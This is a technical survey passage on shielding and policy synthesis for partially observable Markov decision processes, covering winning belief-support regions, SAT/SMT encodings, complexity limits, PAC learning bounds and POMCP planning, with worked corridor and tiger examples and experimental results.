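No term in the left sum is negative, so $f_s = 0$ for every state in the support. The right sum is an average of numbers that are at most 1, so $g_s = 1$ for each of these states. A belief with the same support, or a subset of it, only weights these zeros and ones differently, so the policy succeeds from there too. The argument fails for a threshold of 99% because the weights then matter.

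The agent can track its support without probabilities. After an action and an observation, the new support consists of the states that the action can lead to from the old support and that fit the observation. A support is winning if some policy succeeds almost surely from it, and a winning region is a set of winning supports. The shield allows an action only if every support that could result lies in the region.

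The corridor from the previous section illustrates this. A robot must grab the treasure in the last of three cells without hitting a wall or grabbing too early. Here all three cells look the same. The model has five states, one for each cell plus success and failure.

| Cells the robot may be in | Left | Right | Grab | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | loses | {2} | loses | yes |
| {2} | {1} | {3} | loses | yes |
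| {3} | {2} | loses | treasure | yes |
| {1, 2} | may lose | {2, 3} | may lose | no |
| {2, 3} | {1, 2} | may lose | may lose | no |
| {1, 3} or {1, 2, 3} | may lose | may lose | may lose | no |

The shield allows only "right" in {1}, either direction in {2}, and "left" or "grab" in {3}. From {1, 2}, the robot could alternate between right and left forever without losing, but it would never find out where it is, so it could never grab safely. A shield for "never lose" would therefore accept {1, 2} and {2, 3}, but a reach-avoid shield rejects both.

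Even the reach-avoid shield cannot force the robot to make progress, because the robot can keep moving between cells 2 and 3. Junges, Jansen and Seshia prove that the agent reaches the goal with probability one if it is fair, meaning that it keeps trying every allowed action. Most reinforcement learning agents are fair because they choose actions partly at random.

### Growing the winning region with a solver

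A POMDP with $n$ states can have up to $2^n-1$ belief supports, so listing them all soon becomes impossible (the decision problem is EXPTIME-complete). Junges, Jansen and Seshia work backwards from the goal instead. They adapt the SAT encoding of Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies to search for memoryless policies, which here choose an action by the current observation alone:

1. At the start, the known region contains only the goal.
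2. The solver looks for a memoryless policy that succeeds almost surely from some support outside the known region.
3. For each observation, the algorithm adds the set of states from which this policy succeeds. They can form a single support because the same policy works from all of them.
4. The algorithm adds a shortcut, a new action that means "follow this policy from now on". It leads to the goal from the states where the policy succeeds and to a trap from all others, so the solver can use it only where the agent is certain to be in one of the right states.
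5. The algorithm returns to step 2 and stops when the solver finds nothing new.

In the final version, the shortcuts are variables in the encoding, and the agent may also take one action first and a shortcut afterwards. The encoding replaces the maximum path length $k$ with a real number for each state, and requires that some possible successor has a lower number unless the agent takes a shortcut. Because the constraints compare real numbers, the algorithm uses the SMT solver Z3.

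In the corridor, a memoryless policy has to treat all cells alike. The solver first finds "grab", which works only from {3}. In the second round, it finds "move right, then take the shortcut" from {2}, and in the third, the same from {1}. No other support is winning, so the algorithm stops. A finite-state controller needs three memory states for this task, but the algorithm doesn't require anyone to choose that number in advance.

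The result is sound because the algorithm adds a support only when it has a policy that leads from that support to the goal or into the known region. The algorithm can stop at any time, since a missing support makes the shield stricter but not unsafe.

However, the algorithm can miss winning supports if the agent has to repeat a cycle of different actions. Suppose two cells look the same. In cell 1, moving right leads either to the exit or to cell 2, and moving left leads to a trap. In cell 2, moving left leads either to the exit or to cell 1, and moving right leads to a trap. A robot that knows which cell it is in can alternate between right and left, and gets out with probability one. But no memoryless policy works, and a shortcut for either cell would first require one for the other, so the algorithm misses both winning supports. It finds them if the model includes one extra bit of memory,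 which doubles the number of states.

In the tiger problem, the supports {tiger left} and {tiger right} are winning because the agent can open the door without the tiger. However, listening never narrows the agent's support to either one, so the winning region is effectively empty for the agent.

Conclusive observations can change this, but the agent needs one for each side. Suppose it sometimes hears a scratch that occurs only when the tiger is on the left. If the tiger is on the right, the agent never hears a scratch and stays uncertain, so the initial support is still not winning. Adding a growl that occurs only when the tiger is on the right gives the version with rare revealing sounds, where the initial support is winning. The solver finds a suitable policy in the first round because the action depends only on the latest sound.

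### Experiments with winning regions

Junges, Jansen and Seshia compared the iteration with two alternatives on six grid problems, each in two sizes, with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The first is their version of the earlier SAT encoding, which searches for a single policy. They ran it with the best memory size and path length, which they had found by hand. The second runs a model checker on all belief supports and stores them as decision diagrams, a compact representation of large sets. The table shows half of the results.

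| Problem | States | Belief supports | Iteration, first policy | Iteration, whole region | Earlier SAT encoding | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, 4×4 | 331 | $3.5 \times 10^{5}$ | 17 s | 19 s | 120 s | 400 s |
| Rocks, 6×6 | 816 | $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 226 s | 753 s | timeout | timeout |
| Refuel, 6×6 | 270 | $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 2 s | 6 s | 2 s | 219 s |
| Evade, 7×7 | 8,108 | $4.4 \times 10^{11}$ | 576 s | 613 s | 270 s | timeout |
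| Avoid, 7×7 | 13,021 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | 40 s | 745 s | 53 s | timeout |
| Obstacle, 8×8 | 65 | $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ | under 1 s | 30 s | 195 s | out of memory |

The earlier encoding was faster on Evade, where one memory state is enough, but its results depend heavily on the parameters. With two memory states and a path length of 30 for every instance, it solved only four of the 12.

For a shield, it is worth computing the whole region. On the larger Rocks problem, the region contained about $10^{13}$ supports when the solver found the first policy and almost $10^{26}$ at the end. These counts include supports the agent may never encounter, so they do not directly measure how much freedom it gains. The decision diagrams always give the largest winning region. Junges, Jansen and Seshia report that the iteration found the same regions on their benchmarks, but the decision diagrams finished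 on only three of the 12 instances, so this is unconfirmed for the other nine.

### Deep reinforcement learning with a shield

A shield of this kind works with any method that chooses actions, including an online planner such as POMCP. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli instead derive rule-based shields from a planner's past behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined the first kind of shield with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. They used the same six problems, which have 37 to 5,976 states, and computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds. In some tests the agent also received its belief support as an input.

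The table below shows the number of violations for REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six problems. An episode can have at most one violation. In the last two rows, the shield was fully active only for the first 1,000 episodes.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
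| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, because the agents trained in simulations of the same models that Carr and colleagues used to compute the shields. The more informative result is that an agent can learn much of the safe behaviour from a shield that is gradually removed, although five violations are still too many for a robot that must never collide.

Shields also often improved the returns. In Obstacle, where the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing its exact position, an agent that acted at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so a learner would soon see its first reward. In Avoid, where the agent has to get past patrolling robots, an unshielded agent learned to stay in its corner and got a return of −100, while the best possible return is 991. In Obstacle, an unshielded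 agent that received the belief support and the list of safe actions as inputs still did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observations.

However, DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best policy even with a shield. In Evade, where the agent has to escape from a faster robot, the shield hardly improved the trained agent, because it mostly blocked actions that would very rarely have led to a collision. A random agent reached the goal in only 8% of episodes with a shield, compared with about 1% without one. In Refuel, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. An unshielded agent risked running out and often arrived in fewer than 13 steps, while a shielded agent had to turn back and recharge. The unshielded agent therefore earned more reward when episodes were very short.

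### When the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of shielding. They consider it unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, because without a model there is no way to know which actions are safe. In their construction, a wrong abstraction can remove all protection, because once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. A designer should therefore watch for such events and have a fallback, such as stopping the robot.

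For POMDPs, Carr and colleagues show which errors a shield tolerates. The probabilities and rewards in the model can be wrong or missing. For a reach-avoid requirement, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may contain extra transitions but must not lack a real one. (The sentence before their theorem states this condition the wrong way round, but their definition is correct.)

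Both kinds of error can occur in the tiger problem with conclusive sounds. If the model includes a scratch and a growl that never occur in reality, the agent listens forever, so it stays safe but never finds the treasure. If the agent can in fact hear a scratch when the tiger is on the right, the shield may allow it to open the tiger's door.

Even a model without probabilities must specify which events are impossible, and no amount of data can prove that. If an event does not occur in 3,000 independent trials, its probability is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but it may not be zero. Such a bound can still be used when the requirement sets a probability threshold. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each transition probability from samples and build a shield that respects the threshold for every value in these ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, which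 they do with a chosen level of confidence, the shielded agent is safe even while it learns. In their experiments, shields built from single estimates could violate the requirement, while theirs remained safe and allowed higher returns as the number of samples grew. The method requires an agent that can observe its state, and the samples must come from earlier runs or a simulator.

Other recent work addresses the effort of building shields and their lack of flexibility. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) assembles shields from parts, and *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with safety requirements that contain parameters.

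### When certainty forbids too much

A shield for almost-sure requirements ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely event can rule out an action that is useful almost every time. Suppose that in the corridor with the treasure, each move can fail and leave the robot where it was, without the robot noticing. If it moves right from cell 1, its support becomes {1, 2}, which is not winning. The only winning support left is {3}, so the shield has no safe action for a robot that starts in cell 1, even if a move fails only once in 10,000 attempts.

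A better sensor solves this problem. If the robot can recognise cell 3, it can keep moving right until it gets there and then grab the treasure, however often its moves fail. The support {1, 2} is then winning too, and the solver finds the policy in a single round.

If no better sensor is available, the designer can leave very unlikely events out of the model and accept a small risk. If these events have a combined probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, the probability that the guarantee fails within $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$. In the corridor, going straight to the treasure takes two moves, so the risk is at most 0.0002. But if a learner explores for 500 moves, there is about a 5% chance that at least one move fails. After a failed move, the learner's support is wrong and the shield may allow it to walk into a wall.

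## Why exact synthesis stops scaling

Exact synthesis either finds a policy that provably meets the requirement or proves that none exists. The methods described so far sometimes run out of time on models with only 22 states, and few of them can handle more than about a hundred thousand. They scale poorly because the underlying decision problem is hard, the constraints grow much faster than the model, and the methods need a complete model, which may be too large to write down. There are good objections to each point, and some of them show how far exact synthesis can still go.

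### What no algorithm can decide

Suppose an agent with unlimited time has to reach its goal without entering a trap, with a probability above some threshold. Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether a suitable policy exists. Roughly, this is because a belief can store an unlimited amount of information. In the tiger problem, it records how many more sounds have come from one side than the other, and this difference can be any whole number. Two such counters are enough to run any computer program. One can therefore build a POMDP in which the agent's actions have to spell out a run of a given program, while the hidden state checks randomly chosen details. The agent cannot see which details are checked, so it succeeds with high probability only if it spells out a correct run that halts. An algorithm that could decide whether a suitable policy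 exists could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

Despite this result, a designer can still find a policy that works if one exists. The probability of success within $k$ steps approaches the overall probability of success as $k$ grows, so any policy that beats the threshold does so within some finite number of steps. A search through longer and longer policy trees therefore eventually finds one. According to *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), finite memory is also enough when the agent has to avoid bad states forever with a probability above a threshold. Checking a single controller takes only polynomial time.

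The difficulty is proving that no policy beats the threshold. If none does, the search goes on forever, and the designer has no general test for when to give up. Each round gives a lower bound on the best possible probability, but no algorithm can produce upper bounds that are certain to close the gap. One upper bound is the probability the agent could achieve if it saw the state. If the agent in the tiger problem could not listen, this bound would be 1, although the agent could do no better than 0.5. Discounted rewards avoid this problem because a planner can calculate a limit on how much distant rewards add. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward received after 200 steps counts for less than 0.004% of its original value.

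Whether a requirement is decidable can depend on small differences. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows that it is easy to decide whether an agent can reach a goal with a probability above zero. The method uses a graph with an edge from one state to another whenever some action can lead there. If the graph contains a path to the goal, an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random has a nonzero probability of following it. If there is no path, no policy can reach the goal. To handle traps, one deletes them from the graph first.

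But if the agent has to visit the goal infinitely often, it is undecidable even whether it can do so with a probability above zero, a result that Zhou and colleagues attribute to Baier and colleagues (2008). In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that has to find the treasure again and again without ever meeting the tiger has a chance only if its risk shrinks fast enough from round to round. An algorithm would have to decide whether the agent can make its risk shrink that fast, and this can depend on the exact probabilities.

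### What the decidable cases cost

The problem often becomes decidable if the designer limits the number of steps or the policy's memory, or requires certainty instead of a probability threshold. The table uses three standard complexity classes. NP-complete problems are as hard as SAT. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that it can solve in exponential time.

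| Requirement | Number of steps | Memory of the policy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid, probability above zero | unlimited | unlimited | path search in a graph |
| Reach-avoid, threshold | unlimited | fixed size, deterministic | NP-complete |
| Reach-avoid, threshold | fixed | unlimited | PSPACE-complete |
| Reach-avoid, almost surely | unlimited | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete |
| Visit infinitely often, almost surely | unlimited | unlimited | EXPTIME-complete |
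| Any LTL formula, almost surely | unlimited | finite, any size | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach-avoid, threshold | unlimited | unlimited | undecidable |
| Visit infinitely often, probability above zero | unlimited | unlimited | undecidable |
| Reach and stay, almost surely | unlimited | unlimited | undecidable |
| Any LTL formula, threshold | unlimited | finite, any size | undecidable |

The LTL rows come from the 2014 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues and measure difficulty by the combined size of the model and the automaton, so a long formula can add to the difficulty.

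With a fixed number of steps, the policy tree can be exponentially large. An algorithm can search it one branch at a time and store only the current branch, which takes little memory but a lot of time. It is not known whether PSPACE-complete or NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time, but EXPTIME-complete problems provably cannot.

The policy may also be too large to write down. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues proves that a policy for an almost-sure requirement can need exponentially many memory states, even if it may randomise. Suppose a robot has to walk through a door that opens briefly every 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13 steps. The robot does not know which interval applies, cannot see the door, and crashes if it tries to go through while the door is closed. If the door was open at step 0, the robot can next be certain that it is open at step 30,030, the lowest common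 multiple of the six intervals. The model needs only 43 states: 41 for the interval and the time since the door last opened, one for success and one for a crash. But a finite-state controller needs 30,030 memory states to count the steps. The SAT encoding for almost-sure reachability described earlier would need about 39 billion variables just for the paths to the goal.

A short computer program can do the same job with a 15-bit counter, so the example is hard for methods that list every memory state, but not for every method. Worst cases like this may also be rare in practice. In theory, the 2014 algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues may need up to $2^{6|S|}$ memory states for a model with $|S|$ states, which is about $10^{72}$ for 40 states. But they stored information only about the states that are possible at the moment, which made the running time exponential in the size of the largest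 reachable belief support instead of the total number of states. This support is often small, and they solved standard robotics problems with thousands of states.

Not all hard cases are contrived, however. The navigation problem on which SMPMC timed out with four memory states was an ordinary 4×3 grid. It is also difficult to tell in advance whether a problem is hard, because that depends on which supports the agent can reach and how much memory it needs.

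### Counting plans and belief supports

A three-step policy tree for the tiger problem has one decision point at the start, two after the first observation and four after the second. The agent can choose among three actions at each of the seven points, so there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ different trees. With five steps there are 31 points and $3^{31}$ trees, or about 618 trillion. With seven steps there are about $4 \times 10^{60}$ trees.

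These numbers greatly overstate the work an algorithm has to do. If the run ends when the agent opens a door, the tree needs no branches after that, and the number of five-step trees falls to about 229 million. The order of the sounds does not affect the agent's belief. After four sounds there are 16 possible sequences but only five possible leads, so the agent can have only 15 combinations of belief and remaining steps over the whole run. An algorithm that works backwards from the last step can find the tree most likely to succeed by evaluating three actions for each combination, 45 evaluations in total.

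But the tiger problem is unusually simple because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens. Suppose it changes sides with probability 0.1 before each sound. If the agent hears the tiger first on the left and then on the right, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.385. The opposite order gives 0.615. Because the order matters, the number of beliefs can double with each sound. In most robotics problems something moves between observations, so an exact method cannot rely on different histories leading to the same belief.

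For almost-sure requirements, belief supports replace beliefs, and there are only finitely many of them. If 40 states look alike to the agent, there are $2^{40}-1$ possible supports, or about 1.1 trillion. Storing even one bit per support to record whether it is winning would take 137 gigabytes.

Better sensors greatly reduce this number. If the 40 states fall into ten groups of four and the agent can always tell which group it is in, only $10 \times (2^4-1) = 150$ supports are possible. But better sensors can make the search in bounded policy synthesis harder, so which method scales better depends partly on the sensors.

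The automaton for the temporal-logic formula adds to the growth. If a robot has to visit three areas in any order, the automaton needs eight states to record which areas the robot has visited. If the robot can detect when it enters each area, it can track the automaton's state, and the number of supports grows at most by a factor of eight. Otherwise, the automaton's state is hidden too, and the product has up to 320 states that look alike and up to $2^{320}$ supports, or about $2 \times 10^{96}$.

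Much faster solvers make exact synthesis feasible for only slightly larger problems. A 1,000-fold speedup lets an algorithm that must check every belief support handle about ten more states that share an observation, and lets one whose work doubles with every step plan about ten steps further. For an algorithm that tries every policy tree in the tiger problem, the same speedup would not allow even one more step, because going from five to six steps multiplies the number of trees by $3^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Larger gains have come from not having to check most candidates, for example by excluding millions of controllers with a single constraint.

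Randomised controllers cause a different problem because they require the solver to handle nonlinear real arithmetic. A model with 1,000 states and a controller with three memory states give 3,000 unknown success probabilities, plus the controller's own unknown probabilities. Complete methods for such constraints exist, but the best-known one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, can take time doubly exponential in the number of unknowns.

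Restricting the search to deterministic policies makes the constraints linear, but may exclude every good policy. In a small example by Winterer and colleagues, a deterministic policy without memory reaches the goal with probability at most 0.5, while any policy that randomises between the two actions reaches it with probability 1. In such cases, it is enough to add fixed random mixtures of actions to the policy's choices, as they do, but the problem remains NP-hard.

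### Models that are too large to write down

The encodings described so far refer to individual states and transitions, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose a robot can be in 100 places in a building with 30 doors, each open or closed. The model has $100 \times 2^{30}$ states, or about 107 billion. A simulator only has to store the robot's position and 30 bits, and it can sample the next state almost immediately, but an SMT formula that represents beliefs explicitly needs about 107 billion probabilities for each step.

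Solvers have handled huge systems for decades without listing their states. In bounded model checking, for instance, a formula describes a 30-bit register with 30 variables per step instead of listing $2^{30}$ states. This works because the system is in only one state at each step of a run. A belief, however, assigns a probability to every state, so those 30 variables alone can no longer represent a step.

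If the doors open and close independently, 30 probabilities are enough to describe the robot's belief about them, and factored shields exploit this structure. However, a single observation can make the doors dependent on each other. Suppose the robot hears one of two doors slam but cannot tell which. If it later finds the first still open, it can conclude that the second has closed. The belief then has to include joint probabilities for the two doors, and after enough observations of this kind it may no longer split into small parts.

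### Learning without a model

A reinforcement learning agent can learn from experience without an explicit model. The usual guarantee that it has learned enough is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses two small numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions.

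Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that such a guarantee is possible for all environments only if whether a run satisfies the formula can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. "Stay out of the trap for 100 steps" has this property, but "never enter the trap" and "reach the goal without entering a trap" do not. The theorem is about agents that can see the state, but it also applies to agents that cannot, because an MDP is a special case of a POMDP.

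The proof uses two environments that are difficult to tell apart. Imagine a robot with two levers. Each pull has no effect with probability $1-p$. Otherwise, one lever takes the robot to the goal and the other takes it to a trap, and it stays there for the rest of the run. During training, the robot may start again as often as it likes. If none of its $N$ pulls has any effect, it has learned nothing about which lever is which. In at least one of the two possible environments, it will then fail to learn a good policy with probability at least one half. This happens with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$, which must not exceed $\delta$, so

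$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the robot needs at least 22 pulls if $p$ is 0.1, about 2,300 if $p$ is 0.001, and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Because $p$ is unknown, the robot can never determine whether it has pulled often enough.

A deadline solves the problem because rare events then hardly matter. If the robot has only 100 pulls and $p$ is one in a million, even the right lever leads to the goal with a probability of at most 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. With unlimited time, the right lever leads to the goal with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0, however small $p$ is.

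Yang and colleagues also tested several existing learning algorithms and found that they needed more samples as $p$ decreased. They list four ways around their theorem: use requirements with a fixed horizon, accept whatever accuracy the algorithm achieves, assume something about the environment, or replace LTL with a similar but less demanding logic.

In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) agree that a guarantee based only on the numbers of states and actions is impossible, so they add an assumption about the environment through a parameter called the recurrence time, $T$. With high probability, a run of $T$ steps has entered a set of states that it will never leave and has visited every state in that set at least twice, so it shows what will happen in the long term. In the lever example, $T$ is about 4,600 steps if $p$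 is 0.001 and the permitted error is 1%.

The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from samples. It treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it were certain to succeed, which leads the agent to try it. The algorithm stops when the best policy in the estimated model no longer reaches such actions within $T$ steps. The number of samples is polynomial in $T$ and the other parameters, so the algorithm gives a PAC guarantee if $T$ is known.

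If $T$ is unknown, a lower limit $p_{min}$ on all transition probabilities above zero gives an upper bound:

$$T \leq 2|S|\,\frac{\log(\varepsilon/2)}{\log\!\big(1-p_{min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

For ten states, $p_{min} = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is about a trillion steps. Many environments settle much sooner, but the user would need another way to know that.

The guarantee applies only to the policy at the end of training, and the algorithm deliberately tries unknown actions until then. This is fine in a simulator, but a real robot may be destroyed the first time it enters a trap. A shield can prevent this if the designer knows which transitions are possible. In the lever example, that knowledge would also make learning unnecessary, because it would show which lever can lead to the goal.

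### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard SAT is. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three variables or negated variables. It states that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps on some formulas with $n$ variables. OpenAI and Anthropic independently produced algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Shorter proofs soon followed, including an elementary 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026) describes in *An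 elementary refutation of ETH*.

SAT solvers are central to several of the synthesis methods, but the hardness results for the underlying problems have not changed. The undecidability results and the lower bound for EXPTIME-complete problems still hold because they never depended on the hypothesis. The NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems in the table remain complete for their classes, and whether P equals NP is still open.

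The new algorithms do not speed up every problem that can be translated into SAT. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow points out that they do not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating policy synthesis into SAT also adds too many. For a five-state controller in the tiger problem, the encoding for almost-sure reachability uses 165 variables to describe the controller and another 440 to check which states it reaches and whether it can get to the goal. Splitting long clauses into three-literal clauses adds more. The running time of the new algorithms depends on all these variables, whereas an exhaustive search has to try only the values of the 165 that describe the controller. The new algorithms also do not handle the real arithmetic that an SMT solver needs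 for beliefs and thresholds.

The improvement is tiny for formulas of realistic size anyway. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, apart from a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

Even if the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, a formula with a million variables would take about $2^{967{,}000}$ steps instead of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. The actual algorithm does not achieve even this. Szeider calculated from its parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

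Practical solvers such as Minisat and Z3 therefore can't use anything from the refutation. The hypothesis was about the hardest formulas of each size, so it never limited these solvers on typical problems. When most researchers still believed it, Minisat was already finding controllers for models with tens of thousands of states, because it could learn from conflicts and skip almost all of the possible assignments.

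## How POMCP plans and why SMT synthesis does not fit it

Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning (POMCP) chooses each action by simulating many possible futures from the current belief and comparing the average reward of each available action. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP and tested it on a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$ states, far more than any exact synthesis method can handle. However, POMCP never produces a complete policy that a solver could check, and its convergence guarantee covers expected reward, not safety.

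### One decision, step by step

POMCP needs only a simulator, not the transition and observation probabilities. It represents the belief as a set of particles, each a sampled state. If 850 of 1,000 particles have the tiger on the left, the agent's belief that the tiger is there is 0.85.

The planner stores its simulations in a search tree, where each node stands for a history $h$ of actions and observations. The node records how many simulations have passed through it, $N(h)$. For each action $a$, it also records how many of them took that action, $N(ha)$, and their average return, $V(ha)$. The return is the total discounted reward from that point on. To choose an action, POMCP repeats the first five of these steps until its time runs out:

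1. Draw a particle at random and treat it as the true state.
2. Move down the tree. At each node, take the action with the highest value of
$$V(ha) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(ha)}},$$
and let the simulator determine the next state, the observation and the reward.
3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add a node for it.
4. From there, pick actions by a simple rule, usually at random, until the run ends or discounting makes later rewards negligible. This part of the simulation is a rollout.
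5. Update the counts and average returns at every node on the path.
6. When time runs out, take the action with the highest average return at the top of the tree.
7. After the real observation, keep only the part of the tree below that action and observation. The simulated states that reached this node become the new particles.

The formula in step 2 is the upper-confidence rule. Its first term is higher for actions that have done well so far, and its second is higher for actions the planner has rarely tried. An untried action has an infinite score, so the planner tries every action at least once. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Silver and Veness set it to the difference between the highest and lowest returns in trial runs.

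### Five simulations of the tiger problem

Suppose the tiger problem ends when the agent opens a door, there is no discounting, and $c$ is 110, the difference between finding the treasure and meeting the tiger. The tree contains only the initial history, and half of the particles have the tiger on each side. The first five simulations might go as follows:

| Simulation | Tiger in the particle | First action | What happens next | Return | New average for this action |
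|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | listen | sound from the left, then the rollout opens the right door | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | left | open left | tiger | −100 | −100 |
| 3 | left | open right | treasure | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | right | open right | tiger | −100 | −45 |
| 5 | right | listen | sound from the right, then the rollout opens the right door | −101 | −46 |

The first three simulations try each action once. Before the fourth, the second term of the formula is 115.3 for every action, and opening the right door has the highest score, 125.3. The fourth simulation opens that door and finds the tiger, which lowers the action's score to 46.6. Listening then has the highest score, 138.5.

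If time ran out after the fifth simulation, the agent would open the right door, because −45 is the highest average. It would have a 50% chance of meeting the tiger.

More simulations correct this mistake, but only because of the tree. If the agent listens once and then acts at random, its expected return is −46.5, which is worse than the −45 for opening a door immediately. A planner that used only random rollouts would therefore open a door however many simulations it ran. In POMCP, the node for "listened, heard the tiger on the left" gradually collects its own averages, and the planner learns to open the right door or listen again there. The average for listening then rises towards its true value under the best policy, which is about 5.2. (This policy waits for a lead of three sounds. It is more cautious than the one Kaelbling and colleagues found because there is no next round to hurry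 towards.)

Suppose the agent now listens and hears the tiger on the left. Simulations with the tiger on the left produced this sound 85% of the time, and those with the tiger on the right produced it 15% of the time. About 85% of the particles at the matching node therefore have the tiger on the left, which matches the result of Bayes' rule, although the planner never calculated a probability.

Silver and Veness found that the tree made a large difference in Rock Sample. On an 11×11 map with 11 rocks and 247,808 states, POMCP earned 20.0 on average with one second per action, while rollouts alone earned 8.7. The offline planner SARSOP earned 21.6 after computing for about 1,000 seconds. On a 15×15 map with 7.4 million states, SARSOP could not run and POMCP earned 15.3. POMCP was given some hints about which actions were promising in these tests. In Pac-Man it averaged 260 points without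 hints, twice as many as rollouts alone. Touching a ghost ends the game and loses the agent 100 points, the value of ten food pellets, so an agent can have a high average and still die often.

### What the convergence guarantees cover

Silver and Veness prove that, for a suitable $c$, the average returns converge to the values of the best policy as the number of simulations grows. The bias shrinks in proportion to $\log N(h)/N(h)$. The theorem assumes a finite horizon and simulations that start from the exact belief, which particles only approximate.

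This does not bound the error after a given number of simulations, such as the five above. Finding such a bound is difficult because the usual formulas for averages assume independent samples from a fixed distribution. In POMCP, the choice of action depends on earlier returns, and the returns at a node change as the tree below it improves.

Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, get around this by changing the second term of the upper-confidence rule. In their default version, it is proportional to $N(h)^{1/4}/\sqrt{N(ha)}$, which makes the planner explore more. If there are finitely many observations, the estimated value $\hat V_n$ of the current belief after $n$ simulations then satisfies

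$$\Pr\!\left(|\hat V_n - V^*| \geq \frac{z}{\sqrt n}\right) \leq 2\beta z^{-\xi}$$

for every $z \geq 1$, where $V^*$ is the true value and $\beta$ and $\xi$ are constants. At a fixed level of confidence, 100 times as many simulations make the error bound ten times smaller. However, $\beta$ depends on the problem, including the number of actions, the depth of the tree and how close the best two actions are.

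Continuous observations, such as distance readings, cause another problem. Two simulations almost never produce the same reading, so each would create a new node and the planner could not average over repeated visits. Kong and Indelman's planner Voro-POMCPOW groups similar readings into cells. It makes some readings the centres of cells and treats every other reading as the nearest centre. The number of cells grows more slowly than the number of visits. Grouping adds a second part to the error bound for the loss of precision. This part shrinks as the cells become smaller, provided that a small change in a reading changes the belief only slightly.

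In a small navigation test, Voro-POMCPOW had an average return of 6.04, compared with 6.09 for the existing planner POMCPOW, so the guarantee reduced performance only slightly. Kong and Indelman also computed the error bound for a search with 5,000 simulations and a horizon of three steps, and found with 90% confidence that the error was at most 2.02. Rewards in this test lie between 0 and 1, so the total discounted return over three steps cannot exceed 2.85. A bound of 2.02 therefore narrows down the true value very little, although Kong and Indelman consider it evidence that the bound is practical.

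Even a perfect estimate would not make the agent safe. With enough simulations, POMCP would make the mining robot from the first section skip its sensor, because skipping it gives the highest average reward.

### The 2023 claim and its citations

*Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023) makes the claim quoted earlier, that nobody had applied SMT-based synthesis to online, approximate planners such as POMCP. Just before this claim, the paper cites five works as examples of SMT-based methods for synthesising or verifying safe policies. Only one of these clearly uses an SMT solver to synthesise a policy for an agent that cannot see the full state.

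That one is the 2018 paper on bounded policy synthesis by Wang and colleagues.

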